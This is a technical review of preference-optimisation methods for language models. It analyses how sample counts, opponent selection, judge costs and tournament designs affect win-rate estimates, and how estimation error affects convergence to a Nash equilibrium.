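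The results for online IPO, which is closer to preference regression, were less consistent. With 20% trusted labels, the correction raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% according to Haiku, but changed it from 67.7% to 67.0% according to GPT-6 Luna, a judge that was not used in training. With 30% trusted labels, the correction made almost no difference to the win rate according to Haiku, but lowered it from 68.8% to 63.5% according to Luna. This kind of correction moves the policy towards the preferences of whoever supplied the trusted labels, which other judges may not share.

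## What happened when the number of samples was varied?

Changing the number of samples made little difference in the two studies closest to Nash-style training, where length-controlled win rates moved by about two points at most. In a third study, which trained on reward scores, results improved steadily with more samples when the model was trained on its own responses. The first two studies did not isolate the effect of the estimate's precision, and all three used older models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

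### Two or five responses in SPPO's estimate

Wu and colleagues varied K in SPPO, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. In both arms of the experiment, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and PairRM picked the best and the worst of the five for training. Only the estimate of these two responses' win rates differed. With K = 5, it averaged over all five responses. With K = 2, it used only the two selected ones, so the estimate for the best response y₁ against the worst response y₂ was

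P̂(y₁ ≻ πₜ | x) = [1/2 + P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)] / 2.

The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with win rates in percent and average answer lengths in characters.

| Round | Length-controlled, K = 2 | Length-controlled, K = 5 | Raw, K = 2 | Raw, K = 5 | Length, K = 2 | Length, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85 | 24.79 | 23.53 | 23.51 | 1,948 | 1,855 |
| 2 | 26.91 | 26.89 | 27.24 | 27.62 | 1,999 | 2,019 |
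| 3 | 28.26 | 28.53 | 28.22 | 31.02 | 1,961 | 2,163 |

The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 17.11%, so the K = 2 arm achieved 98% of the K = 5 arm's gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimated win rate.

The only sizeable difference is a 2.8-point gap in the final raw win rates, and it is weak evidence for K = 5. The K = 5 model's answers were 10% longer by then, and most of the gap disappears after adjusting for length. Chance could also explain the gap. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a raw win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two independent evaluations has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would give a smaller standard error, but it would not account for variation between training runs.

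The experiment may also have changed the regression targets very little. Suppose the best response beats the other four with probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the worst response is the one it beats with probability 0.9. The two estimates are then

K = 5: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/5 = 0.70

K = 2: (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70.

Two errors in the K = 2 estimate cancel here. The estimate is too high because the worst of five responses is an unusually easy opponent, and too low because the best response's comparison with itself counts for half of the estimate instead of a fifth. The cancellation is exact whenever the best response's margins over the others rise in equal steps, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 above one half.

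The estimated win rate cannot exceed 0.75 for K = 2, but it can reach 0.9 for K = 5. If the best response beats each other response with probability 0.95, the estimates are 0.725 for K = 2 and 0.86 for K = 5. At SPPO's step size of 1,000, the targets are then 225 and 360, so when PairRM is very confident, K = 2 acts like a smaller step size. That might be why the K = 2 model's answers stopped getting longer, although they were longer than the K = 5 model's after the first round. This explanation is inferred from the formulas, and PairRM's actual probabilities may have followed a different pattern.

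The result does not show that two samples per prompt are enough, because both arms selected the training pair from all five responses. If response quality follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of five are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart, while two random responses are 1.1 apart. With two responses per prompt, a model would therefore train on pairs about half as far apart in quality. The experiment also used soft labels throughout, so it did not test how many opponents are needed to average out random verdicts.

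### One to seven samples in Direct Nash Optimization

In 2024, Tsai and colleagues used their re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds, varying the number of responses the model wrote to each prompt (1, 3, 5 or 7). GPT-4o wrote one additional answer to each prompt and rated all the candidates side by side. Training used pairs in which the preferred response had a high rating and the other had a clearly lower one. GPT-4o also judged the final evaluation, which compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4o's own.

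| Samples per prompt | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | Selected pairs | Pairs that prefer GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.90% | 39.68% | 3,251 | 6,733 | 60% |
| 3 | 45.96% | 41.37% | 2,700 | 28,346 | 53% |
| 5 | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 | 68,524 | 31% |
| 7 | 44.15% | 38.75% | 3,116 | 68,819 | 21% |

Every setting improved on the untrained model's length-controlled win rate of 31.71% by at least 12 points. The gains showed no trend with the number of samples.

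DNO's practical version uses ratings instead of estimated win rates, so K in this experiment is the number of candidates to choose from. Increasing K doesn't average out errors in a rating, as adding opponents would for a win rate. The sweep therefore tests whether a wider choice of pairs helps, and provides little evidence about how precise a regression target must be.

Changing the number of samples also changed the amount of training and the mix of pairs. Each round made one pass over its pairs, so a run with ten times as many pairs had about ten times as many updates. With one sample, every pair compared the model's own response with GPT-4o's. With seven samples, two thirds of the pairs compared two of the model's own responses, so a smaller share included a GPT-4o response. The extra training and the smaller share of GPT-4o pairs may have offset each other.

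GPT-4o's answers made more difference than the number of samples. When Tsai and colleagues removed them from the five-sample setting, the length-controlled win rate fell from 43.90% to 36.97%. Part of that drop may reflect GPT-4o's bias toward answers like its own. GPT-4o's answers also gave every prompt a strong extra candidate, which could hide a benefit that more samples would bring in pure self-play, where the model learns only from its own responses.

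The number of selected pairs also stopped growing between five and seven samples, even though possible pairs per prompt rose from 15 to 28. Tsai and colleagues discarded any GPT-4o reply that did not contain one rating per candidate, and such failures may have been more common with eight candidates than with six.

Each setting had only one training run. Another five-sample run, in a separate configuration, reached 45.32%, 1.4 points above the five-sample run in the sweep, and its answers were almost 30% shorter. The whole sweep spans only 2.1 points, so the order of the four settings means little. For comparison, a tenfold change in the optimiser's learning rate moved win rates against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points.

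### Fewer pairs with clearer differences

Tsai and colleagues also varied the minimum rating gap between the two responses in a pair. A larger minimum gap gives fewer pairs but more confidence in their order. A trainer with a fixed number of comparisons faces a similar tradeoff between spreading them over many pairs and repeating them on a few.

| Minimum gap | Length-controlled win rate | Selected pairs | Average rating of the rejected response (0 to 6) |
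|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.60% | 148,764 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 37.72% | 55,402 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 38.99% | 24,926 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 37.38% | 13,575 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 38.13% | 1,815 | 0.92 |

The largest gap left only 1,815 pairs, 82 times fewer than the smallest, yet the model trained on them scored slightly higher. Those pairs fill only about 57 training batches. A rough calculation suggests how so few could be enough. If ratings behave like noisy votes, the noise in one comparison is about five times the signal for a preference of 60%, but only three quarters of the signal for a preference of 90%. One pair at 90% would then give about as much information as 43 pairs at 60%, provided that all the pairs reflect the same tendency of the model.

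By this calculation, it would also be better to use comparisons on clear pairs. The sweep cannot confirm this, because the share of pairs in which GPT-4o's answer was preferred rose from about 30% to between 35% and 38% at the larger gaps. A very low-rated response may also teach only general lessons, such as not to ramble. AlpacaEval rewards these lessons, but a good model has already learned them.

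The gap sweep used different scripts from the sample sweep and limited each round to 2,000 training steps. All five of its scores are below the 43.90% from the other pipeline. With the same minimum gap of 2, the two implementations of the method differ by six points, which is far more than any effect within either sweep.

### More reference responses in QRPO

QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, provides a more direct test, because its number of samples affects only the estimate of a response's quantile. Ties aside, this quantile is the response's win rate against the reference model under a judge that always picks the higher reward, so the n reference responses are its opponents.

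Each comparison records only which response scored higher, so it loses the strength of the preference. A response that narrowly outscores 90% of the reference responses has a quantile of 0.9, even if people would prefer it to those responses only slightly more than half the time.

For a true quantile q, the estimate has variance q(1 − q)/n, the same formula as for binary labels. If the training responses also come from the reference model, their true quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a variance of 1/12, while the noise has an average variance of 1/(6n). The fraction of the variation in the targets that reflects real differences in quality is therefore

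(1/12) / [1/12 + 1/(6n)] = n/(n + 2).

The fraction is one third with one reference response, 60% with three, 83% with ten and 91% with twenty. If this fraction determines how well training works, most of the benefit should come from the first ten or so responses.

Matrenok and colleagues tested different values of n with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Magpie-Air, a dataset of general chat prompts. They measured success by the average reward that the trained model's new answers received from ArmoRM, the reward model that also supplied the training rewards. The effect of n depended on the source of the training responses.

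In what Matrenok and colleagues call the offline setting, a stronger model wrote the reference responses, and one to three of them worked nearly as well as more. In their off-policy setting, the model being trained wrote the responses itself before training began, and performance kept improving as the number of responses, n, grew. The setting is off-policy because the responses are not refreshed as the model changes. It resembles a round of SPPO, so it is more relevant to preference regression.

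Their explanation for the early plateau in offline training is that responses from a stronger model mostly outscore the reference responses, so adding more references provides little new information about them. This fits the preferred responses better than the rejected ones. In a preference dataset that they used for offline training, the preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. With a single reference response, the standard error is 0.29 for a quantile of 0.91, but 0.50, the largest possible, for a quantile of 0.45. The plateau probably also comes early because the two groups are so far apart on average that the difference is clear across thousands of rough targets.

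The effect of the number of reference responses also depended on the step size η. With strong regularisation (η = 10), training on the model's own responses needed relatively few reference responses to overtake offline training, but with weak regularisation (η ≈ 333) it needed many just to come close.

The signs of the targets may help to explain this. QRPO raises a response's probability only if its quantile exceeds (log Z)/η, which is 0.77 at η = 10 and 0.983 at η = 333. With exact quantiles, training would therefore raise the probability of 23% of the model's own responses at η = 10 and 1.7% at η = 333. With only a few reference responses, a response's estimated quantile can exceed either threshold only if the response beats all of them. A random response beats all n reference responses with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability is 25% for three reference responses, close to the correct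 23%, but about 57 are needed to reduce it to 1.7%. The wrong signs are noise and do not change the average target, but they often make training reinforce mediocre responses, which is harmful if the model learns them individually.

Offline training produced good benchmark results even with few reference responses. The best Llama model that Matrenok and colleagues trained on Magpie-Air used only one reference response, so every target depended on a single 0 or 1. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 50.6%, compared with 46.3% to 49.2% for three competing methods. This supports the argument that a squared loss can learn from single verdicts, but the methods differed in more than their labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much additional references would have helped.

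The experiment on n has weaknesses too. Matrenok and colleagues chose the best learning rate and checkpoint separately for each n. This is fairer than using settings that suit only one value, but a lower learning rate may compensate for noise and so hide some of its harm. The error bars reflect repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. A higher ArmoRM reward shows only that training optimised ArmoRM better. The reference model never changed, so the experiment did not cover repeated rounds against a changing opponent.

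### Choosing from six responses or from two

Another comparison in the same study bears on K. To train the model on its own responses, Matrenok and colleagues generated six per prompt and paired either the best and worst of the six or two chosen at random. ArmoRM scored the responses in both cases, so the scores were equally precise and only the choice of pair changed.

They ran this comparison with two starting models and two datasets, with and without an extra round of supervised training, making eight comparisons per method. Using the best and worst of six responses led to a higher final reward than using random pairs in six of the eight comparisons for DPO and seven for QRPO. For REBEL, which fits differences in log-ratio to differences in reward with a squared loss, random pairs did better in five comparisons and tied in one.

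REBEL's loss is the closest of the three to the pairwise losses in preference regression, so this result is a reason to doubt that selecting extreme pairs is always worthwhile. However, many of the differences were small, and there was only one training run per setting. The QRPO runs also used only one or three reference responses, so wider differences in quality may have helped compensate for noisy targets.

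### What a clean test would hold fixed

The results in the SPPO and DNO experiments may have been flat because noise averaged out over thousands of prompts, as the theory predicts, or because the experiments barely changed the noise in the targets. The QRPO results show that precision can matter when a model trains on its own responses, at least with thresholded labels and a fixed reference model.

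A clean test would separate the responses used for training from those used as opponents. For each prompt, the policy could generate two training responses, chosen at random instead of by score, and 16 others that serve only as opponents. Each arm would score the same two training responses against the first opponent, the first 4 or all 16. The prompts, number of updates and step size would also stay the same. No response would be compared with itself, so the average size of the targets would not depend on the number of opponents. The opponents should be sampled at the policy's normal temperature, since Matrenok and colleagues noticed that a lower temperature made reference rewards less varied and gave worse results.

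This control is complete only in the first round, because after that the models differ and so write different responses. The researchers would need to report the first-round result separately from the final one.

Comparing models trained on soft labels with models trained on sampled binary labels would show whether the variance of the targets determines model quality. For the earlier response that wins with probability 0.9 or 0.3, averaging six soft labels gives the same variance as averaging 16 binary ones, 0.015. If the theory is right, models trained on targets with equal variance should be equally good, even though the soft labels need far fewer opponents. The binary labels should be drawn at random from the same preference model's probabilities, so that both kinds of target have the same bias.

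Varying the number of prompts would distinguish between the two explanations for the flat results. If averaging over prompts makes K unimportant, K should start to matter when training uses 1,000 prompts instead of 20,000. K should also matter more for rare kinds of prompt, though an overall benchmark score would hide this effect.

The test would also need repeated training runs. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a true difference of one point four times out of five takes about 16 runs per setting, and detecting a difference of three points takes two. The SPPO and DNO experiments used one run per setting, so an effect of a point or two in either direction would go unnoticed.

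## What do comparisons cost, and how can fewer be made?

The work of writing responses is proportional to K, the number of responses per prompt, but the work of judging them in a round-robin grows roughly with the square of K, because each prompt needs K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. The last column of the table assumes 20,000 prompts, about as many as in one round of SPPO.

| Responses K | Comparisons per prompt | Judge calls, both orders | Judge calls for 20,000 prompts, both orders |
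|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 400,000 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 1,120,000 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 4,800,000 |

Researchers present each pair of responses in both orders because many judges favour one position. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Writing-Zero* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

A single call in random order is often enough, and a second call is usually better used on another opponent. If position raises the judge's probability in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, a binary verdict in random order is still right on average. Its variance is no larger than with an unbiased judge, because the variance of a 0 or 1 depends only on its average. For a soft label, a shift of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the variance.

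### From a small preference model to a large judge

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 500. A policy with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 trillion operations to write one response. PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, needs about 1 trillion to read the prompt and two responses. A judge with 32 billion parameters that reads the same text and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning needs about 140 trillion.

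One comparison therefore costs about an eighth as much as generating a response if PairRM is the judge, and about 18 times as much if the large judge is used. In a round-robin of five responses, judging accounts for about a fifth of the total cost with PairRM and 97% with the large judge.

Part of this difference comes from the judge's reasoning, not its size. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) timed three judges built on the same 32-billion-parameter base model during reinforcement learning. Judging took 133 seconds per training step with a reward model that outputs only a score, 210 seconds with a judge that writes a critique and a score for each response, and 560 seconds with a judge that reasons about pairs. The full training runs took 38, 47 and 108 hours.

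A judge that scores responses one at a time needs only K calls for K responses, and comparing the scores requires no further calls. On two benchmarks, the single-response judge of Song and colleagues was almost as accurate as a pairwise judge trained on the same data (77.1% against 77.7%). But single scores cannot represent cyclic preferences.

Tsai and colleagues reduced the number of judging calls in their re-implementation of DNO by having GPT-4o rate six responses in one query. Three rounds on about 64,000 prompts took roughly 126,000 GPT-4o calls, half to produce GPT-4o's own answers and half to rate the candidates. Of the 35 to 45 hours the whole run took, training took 18 to 24 and generating responses 9 to 12, both on four A100 GPUs, and rating took about 6.

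A round-robin of the same six responses would have needed 15 comparisons per prompt, or about 960,000 calls. Rating the six together reduces the number of calls more than the amount of text, because a round-robin would have included each response in five calls instead of one. But when GPT-4o rated the responses together, its own answer always came last, so any position bias affected the same candidate every time.

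### New opponents or repeated verdicts?

With a fixed budget, a trainer can buy more opponents or more verdicts on each one. Suppose a response meets m opponents and receives J independent binary verdicts against each. If writing an opponent costs g and a verdict costs c, the total cost is m(g + Jc). The estimated win rate has variance (Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)]/J)/m, where Var(P) is the noise from sampling opponents and E[P(1 − P)] is the noise in a single verdict. For a fixed budget, m is proportional to 1/(g + Jc), so the variance is proportional to

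(Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)]/J) · (g + Jc).

When this product is multiplied out, only two terms depend on J. One is Var(P) · c · J, which grows with J, and the other is E[P(1 − P)] · g/J, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

J = √[(g/c) · E[P(1 − P)] / Var(P)].

J must be a whole number, and a second verdict pays for itself only if the quantity under the square root is above 2.

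For the response that wins with probability 0.9 or 0.3, E[P(1 − P)]/Var(P) is 0.15/0.09, or about 1.7. If an opponent costs eight times as much as a verdict, the formula gives J = 3.7. At the same total cost, four verdicts per opponent then give a 29% lower variance than one. If a verdict costs 18 times as much as an opponent, J = 0.3, so one verdict per opponent is best.

Repeated verdicts are rarely worthwhile in practice. PairRM needs little compute, but it returns a probability, so there is no verdict noise to average away. Human annotators give noisy verdicts, but each verdict costs far more than a generated response. Repeats are most useful when an inexpensive judge gives only binary verdicts on responses that are expensive to produce, such as reports by an agent that searches the web.

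Preference regression needs the average of repeated verdicts. A majority vote pushes the estimated chance of beating each opponent towards 0 or 1. For example, a response that beats an opponent with probability 0.6 wins a majority of five votes 68% of the time. Jia and colleagues counted a win only if the response won every vote, so with two votes the same response would win 36% of the time. Using two votes instead of one raised their trained model's score only from 8.29 to 8.35 on a public writing benchmark and from 3.84 to 3.86 on their own test set.

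### More responses or more prompts?

The same money could instead pay for new prompts. Let τ² measure how much the ideal training update varies from prompt to prompt. If training uses all K responses, the noise within a prompt has variance a/K + b/(K(K − 1)), where a comes from which responses the policy wrote, and b from particular match-ups and random verdicts. Averaged over N prompts, the update has variance

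[τ² + a/K + b/(K(K − 1))] / N.

If judging is almost free, the cost per prompt is proportional to K. For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to τ²K + a + b/(K − 1), which is smallest at

K = 1 + √(b/τ²).

If judging accounts for almost all of the cost, the cost per prompt is proportional to K(K − 1), and the variance for a fixed budget is proportional to τ²K(K − 1) + a(K − 1) + b. This variance always grows with K, so the best choice is K = 2 on as many prompts as possible.

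It is therefore better to compare a single pair of responses on each of many prompts when the judge is expensive, while larger groups can be worthwhile when it is cheap, especially if its verdicts are noisy. With a cheap judge and b at 16 times τ², for example, the best K is five. The cost of a response should include training on it, which took twice as long as generation in the DNO run. The calculation also assumes an unlimited supply of prompts, and without measured values of b and τ² it can show only whether K should be larger or smaller, not its best value.

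The experimental evidence does not settle the question. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a travel-planning agent with different numbers of responses per prompt. Its average win rate against a fixed set of plans was 20.8% with groups of 2, 32.5% with groups of 8 and 41.8% with groups of 16. But the larger groups also took more computation. For the same number of responses, the run with groups of 2 could have used eight times as many prompts as the run with groups of 16. Total computation also varied in the DNO experiment on samples per prompt.

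Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, since a larger group is more likely to contain an unusually good plan. The variance formula does not account for this benefit. However, the earlier experiment on training judges supported collecting single votes on many pairs, although it did not isolate the effect of that choice. An experiment on the policy itself would need to keep total compute fixed and vary only how it is divided.

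### Fewer comparisons with random opponents

The simplest way to make fewer comparisons is to stop a round-robin early. A round-robin of eight responses can run as seven rounds of four comparisons, with every response meeting a new opponent in each round. If the responses are placed in the schedule at random, stopping after three rounds gives each response three random opponents and takes 12 comparisons in total instead of 28. The estimates are noisier than the full round-robin's but have the same average.

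Each verdict should count toward the win rates of both responses compared. Song and colleagues count 32 comparisons for one pairwise method that drew four opponents for each of eight responses, more than the 28 in a full round-robin. If the verdicts were shared, 16 comparisons would give every response four opponents.

When training uses only two responses per prompt, only those two need win rates. If they are chosen at random, comparing them with each other and with the remaining K − 2 responses takes 2K − 3 comparisons, which is 13 for K = 8 and 29 for K = 16. Each of the two is still compared with every other response, as in a full round-robin.

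Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), a method from Jia and colleagues, goes further and compares every response in the group with a single reference response, picked at random from the same group. This takes K − 1 comparisons. A response scores +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. The researchers had considered using the best response from an earlier group as the reference, but such a reference becomes too easy to beat as the policy improves.

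The reference is a random draw from the policy, so each verdict is a binary label for the win rate. As with any shared opponent, much of the error from an unusually strong reference cancels in the difference between two scores. A pairwise squared loss could therefore use η times the difference between the two labels as its target, which would be right on average. The reference should be left out because BRPO's formula gives it −1 against itself.

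BRPO also discards lopsided groups, and this does introduce bias. For a group of 16, it drops the prompt if 13 or more responses get the same score. If the judge always picked the better response, the reference would be equally likely to have any rank, and the rule would drop seven groups in sixteen after the trainer had generated and compared their responses. The remaining groups all have references of middling quality, so the scores no longer estimate the win rate against the whole policy.

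Training worked even with one opponent and a judge that agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% of creative-writing pairs. BRPO raised the model's score on the researchers' own test set from 1.23 to 3.84, as measured by a separate reward model. Training with a conventional reward model that agreed with people on 64.7% of the pairs reached only 2.83, and the trained model's answers were longer and full of self-justification.

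### What a tournament measures

A knockout compares responses in random pairs and keeps only the winners of each round, so finding a winner among K responses takes K − 1 comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses this method to pick the best of 32 answers with 31 comparisons, instead of the 496 in a full round-robin. For training, which needs a rating for every response, it uses a round-robin or a random subset of the pairs.

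Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, compute training rewards from knockout tournaments. A response earns a point for every round it wins. They run the tournament several times with new random pairings and rescale each response's total so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Points are not proportional to win rates. Suppose the judge always picks the better response, and let q be the share of the policy's responses that a given response beats. In a group of eight, it wins its first match with probability q. To win the second, it must be the best of four, so it has to be better than three random responses, which has probability q³. Winning the third has probability q⁷. The expected number of points is therefore

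q + q³ + q⁷.

A knockout exaggerates differences among good responses and shrinks those among poor ones. Raising the win rate from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.23 points, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.98. Repeating the knockout more times makes the points more precise but does not change this pattern.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a research agent with 7 billion parameters and a judge with 72 billion. With eight responses per prompt, three knockouts took 21 judge calls, compared with 28 for the round-robin. Training with knockouts took 67.77 hours instead of 88.59, and the benchmark score after the first pass through the data was 52.28 instead of 46.25.

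After the second pass, however, the same setting was behind the round-robin, at 47.81 against 50.57. The scores also jump around as the number of knockouts changes:

| Method | Judge calls per prompt | Hours | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 knockout | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
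| 4 knockouts | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 50.57 |

A fourth knockout should only make the reward more precise, yet it lowered the first score by six points and raised the second by seven. Each setting had one training run, so differences of this size may well be chance. Fewer calls explain only about 5 of the 21 hours that three knockouts saved, since four knockouts need as many calls as the round-robin and still took 15.5 hours less.

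### ArenaRL's five tournaments

A random draw can eliminate a strong response early by pairing it with the best one. Zhang and colleagues address this in ArenaRL by seeding the knockout. The policy first writes one response at temperature zero, always taking its most probable token. Each of the other responses, sampled normally, is compared with this anchor, and the results determine the seeding. The top seed is then paired with the bottom seed, the second with the second-lowest, and so on. The final ranking depends on how far each response advances, with average scores breaking ties.

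They compared this scheme with four others, using groups of eight and judging every pair in both orders. The last column gives the trained agent's average win rate on five kinds of travel-planning task. The agent's average before reinforcement learning was 16.4%.

| Tournament | How it works | Comparisons | Win rate of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | Every response meets the anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
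| Swiss system | Responses with equal records meet, three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Two losses eliminate a response, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | Anchor matches, then a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | Every pair meets | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout came within 0.4 points of the round-robin with half the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it estimates the training signal almost as accurately, but this result compares the trained agents and not the rankings themselves. A direct test would run both tournaments on the same groups and measure how often they order two responses the same way. The test set had 250 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of about three points, and a true gap of several points could have gone unnoticed. On single tasks the two methods differed by up to 6.4 points, in both directions. (The paper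 also reports 73.9% agreement, but that figure compares automated judges with people.)

ArenaRL then replaces the results with evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the top response to 0 for the bottom one. Eight nearly identical responses therefore get the same spread of rewards as eight very different ones. These rewards would have the same fault as thresholded labels if used as regression targets.

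### Best, median and worst opponents

In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose opponents while the group's responses are still being generated. They compare each new response with the best, median and worst of those already finished. For eight responses this takes 1 + 2 + 5 · 3 = 18 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 28. For sixteen responses it takes 42 instead of 120.

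The method trains models on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. It calls the judge only when a problem's group of answers is all right or all wrong, because the program then gives every answer the same result. A little under half of the groups needed the judge, which reduced the average to 7.7 judge calls per group. The reduction matters because the main judge had 685 billion parameters and the policy only 8 billion.

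The average benchmark score was 53.9 with the chosen opponents and 53.5 with a full round-robin, so making fewer comparisons did not appear to hurt performance. However, each training step took 25% longer than with the round-robin, perhaps because the model wrote longer solutions.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a response's raw share of wins would depend on the strength of its opponents as well as its own quality. They instead fit Bradley-Terry scores, which give more credit for beating a strong opponent. This correction works if a single score per response explains the verdicts. When preferences are cyclic, the fitted scores depend on which pairs were compared and cannot represent the cycle.

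### Recovering the win rate from chosen opponents

Researchers designed these schemes for policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which make above-average responses more likely and usually rescale the scores within each group. If one response is clearly best, any score that ranks it first moves training towards it. Preference regression needs the size of each win rate as well as the order, because its target is a multiple of the centred win rate. The size of the update and the equilibrium of a cyclic game both depend on the centred win rate.

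Weighting the verdicts can correct for the choice of opponents. Let Iᵢⱼ be 1 if response i beats response j and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢⱼ be the probability, given all earlier verdicts, that the scheme picks j as an opponent for i. Then

P̂ᵢ = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ Iᵢⱼ / sᵢⱼ,

summed over the opponents that i actually met, has the same average as a full round-robin. An opponent that the scheme rarely picks gets a large weight because it stands in for all the times it was passed over.

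Weighting works only if every opponent has some chance of being selected. In a knockout, a response that loses cannot appear in later rounds, so no weight can correct those rounds. The first round is still usable if the draw is random. Reasoning Arena would have to add some random opponents to the best, median and worst responses it uses. ArenaRL's anchor is not a normal sample from the policy, so regression should leave out matches against it.

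Even where the correction is possible, it can waste comparisons. Suppose each of eight responses is compared with the strongest member of its group and one random opponent from the other six. A response that beats the strongest with probability 0.2 and the others with an average probability of 0.6 has a raw average of 0.40, although its win rate against the group is (0.2 + 6 · 0.6)/7 = 0.54. Weighting the random comparison six times as heavily corrects the average but gives a variance of 0.18. Using two random opponents instead would take the same number of comparisons and give a variance of about 0.12.

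For preference regression, choosing opponents at random is simpler than running a tournament and usually more precise. A tournament can still help find good responses to train on, but their win rates should then be estimated against new random opponents.

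## How much estimation error can convergence to a Nash equilibrium tolerate?

Convergence to a Nash equilibrium tolerates random error in the estimated win rates much better than systematic error. Errors that average to zero slow training, but an error that favours the same responses in every round changes the final policy, and more rounds do not correct it.

### The theorem behind SPPO

Wu and colleagues prove that SPPO's average policy π̄ converges to a Nash equilibrium if SPPO runs the multiplicative-weights update exactly. This average policy is a mixture that uses each of the T successive policies equally often. A policy's exploitability is the amount by which the best rival's win rate against it exceeds one half, so an equilibrium has exploitability zero. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the exploitability of π̄ is O(1/√T), so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

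The proof tracks the KL divergence from a fixed rival π to the current policy πₜ. One exact update changes it by

KL(π‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(π‖πₜ) = log Zₜ − η · P(π ≻ πₜ).

Because πₜ wins half of its comparisons with itself, log Zₜ is at most η/2 + η²/8. Adding up all T rounds, and using the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, gives

P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ D/(ηT) + η/8,

where D is the divergence from π to the starting policy. The left side is the average regret, meaning how far a player who always used π would have come out ahead of the policies in training. The best step size is √(8D/T), which makes the right side √(D/(2T)).

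For a language model, D can be very large. If a rival always gives one particular 500-token answer, and the starting policy gives each token a probability of about 37%, then D is about 500 and bringing the bound down to 0.05 takes 100,000 rounds. A rival that draws only from the best 1% of the starting policy's responses has D = log 100, or about 4.6, and still requires about 920 rounds to reach the same bound. After three rounds, the bound for this second rival is 0.88, which is uninformative because exploitability cannot exceed 0.5. At SPPO's step size of 1,000, the term η/8 alone is 125.

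The theorem also assumes that training solves every regression exactly, using the true win rates and the true log Z. SPPO's experiments met none of these conditions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the regression step depends on a sufficiently expressive model and on data that cover the possible inputs well.

### The regret argument with errors added

Suppose the update uses the estimate P(y ≻ πₜ) + eₜ(y), where eₜ(y) is the error in the win rate of y in round t. As long as the estimates stay between 0 and 1, the same steps lead to

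P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ D/(ηT) + η/8 + (1/T) · Σₜ [eₜ(πₜ) − eₜ(π)],

where eₜ(π) is the average error over the responses of π. Errors therefore do harm only when they favour the policy's own responses over the rival's. An error that raises every win rate for a prompt by the same amount cancels.

If no error is larger than ε in size, each bracket is at most 2ε, and so is their average. This bound does not depend on T, so a persistent bias can add up to twice its largest size to the average regret, however long training runs. The bound falls to ε if the preference model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair of responses sum to one, because its errors then average to zero over the policy's own responses.

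That smaller limit is nearly exact in simple cases. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, but the preference model estimates 49%. Training on the model's probabilities ends with a policy that always answers B, and A beats that policy 60% of the time. The model's error is 0.11, and the policy's exploitability is 0.10.

Independent errors with an average of zero partly cancel over rounds. After T rounds, the log-probability of a response contains η times the sum of its estimated win rates. A steady advantage of g adds ηgT to the log-probability, while errors with standard deviation σ add only about ησ√T. With four opponents and binary judgments, σ is about 0.25. An advantage of 0.1 then adds 0.3η after three rounds, compared with about 0.43η from the errors. After 25 rounds, the advantage adds 2.5η and the errors about 1.25η.

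Such errors have a modest effect on the regret bound. They add nothing on average against a rival fixed in advance, and at most σ√(2D/T), or 2σ times the error-free bound, against the best rival in hindsight, whose win rates they may have underestimated by chance. With four binary opponents per response, the bound rises by half, and reaching a given exploitability takes 2.25 times as many rounds as with exact win rates. A single binary opponent (σ = 0.5) doubles the bound and takes four times as many rounds, but it uses less than half as many comparisons overall as four opponents do.

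### Three rounds and the last policy

These savings come from averaging over many rounds, but actual training has few. SPPO, INPO and the re-implementation of DNO all ran for three rounds, and averaging over three rounds reduces the noise by a factor of only 1.7. The noise has to be averaged over prompts instead, but adding prompts does not reduce a bias that they all share.

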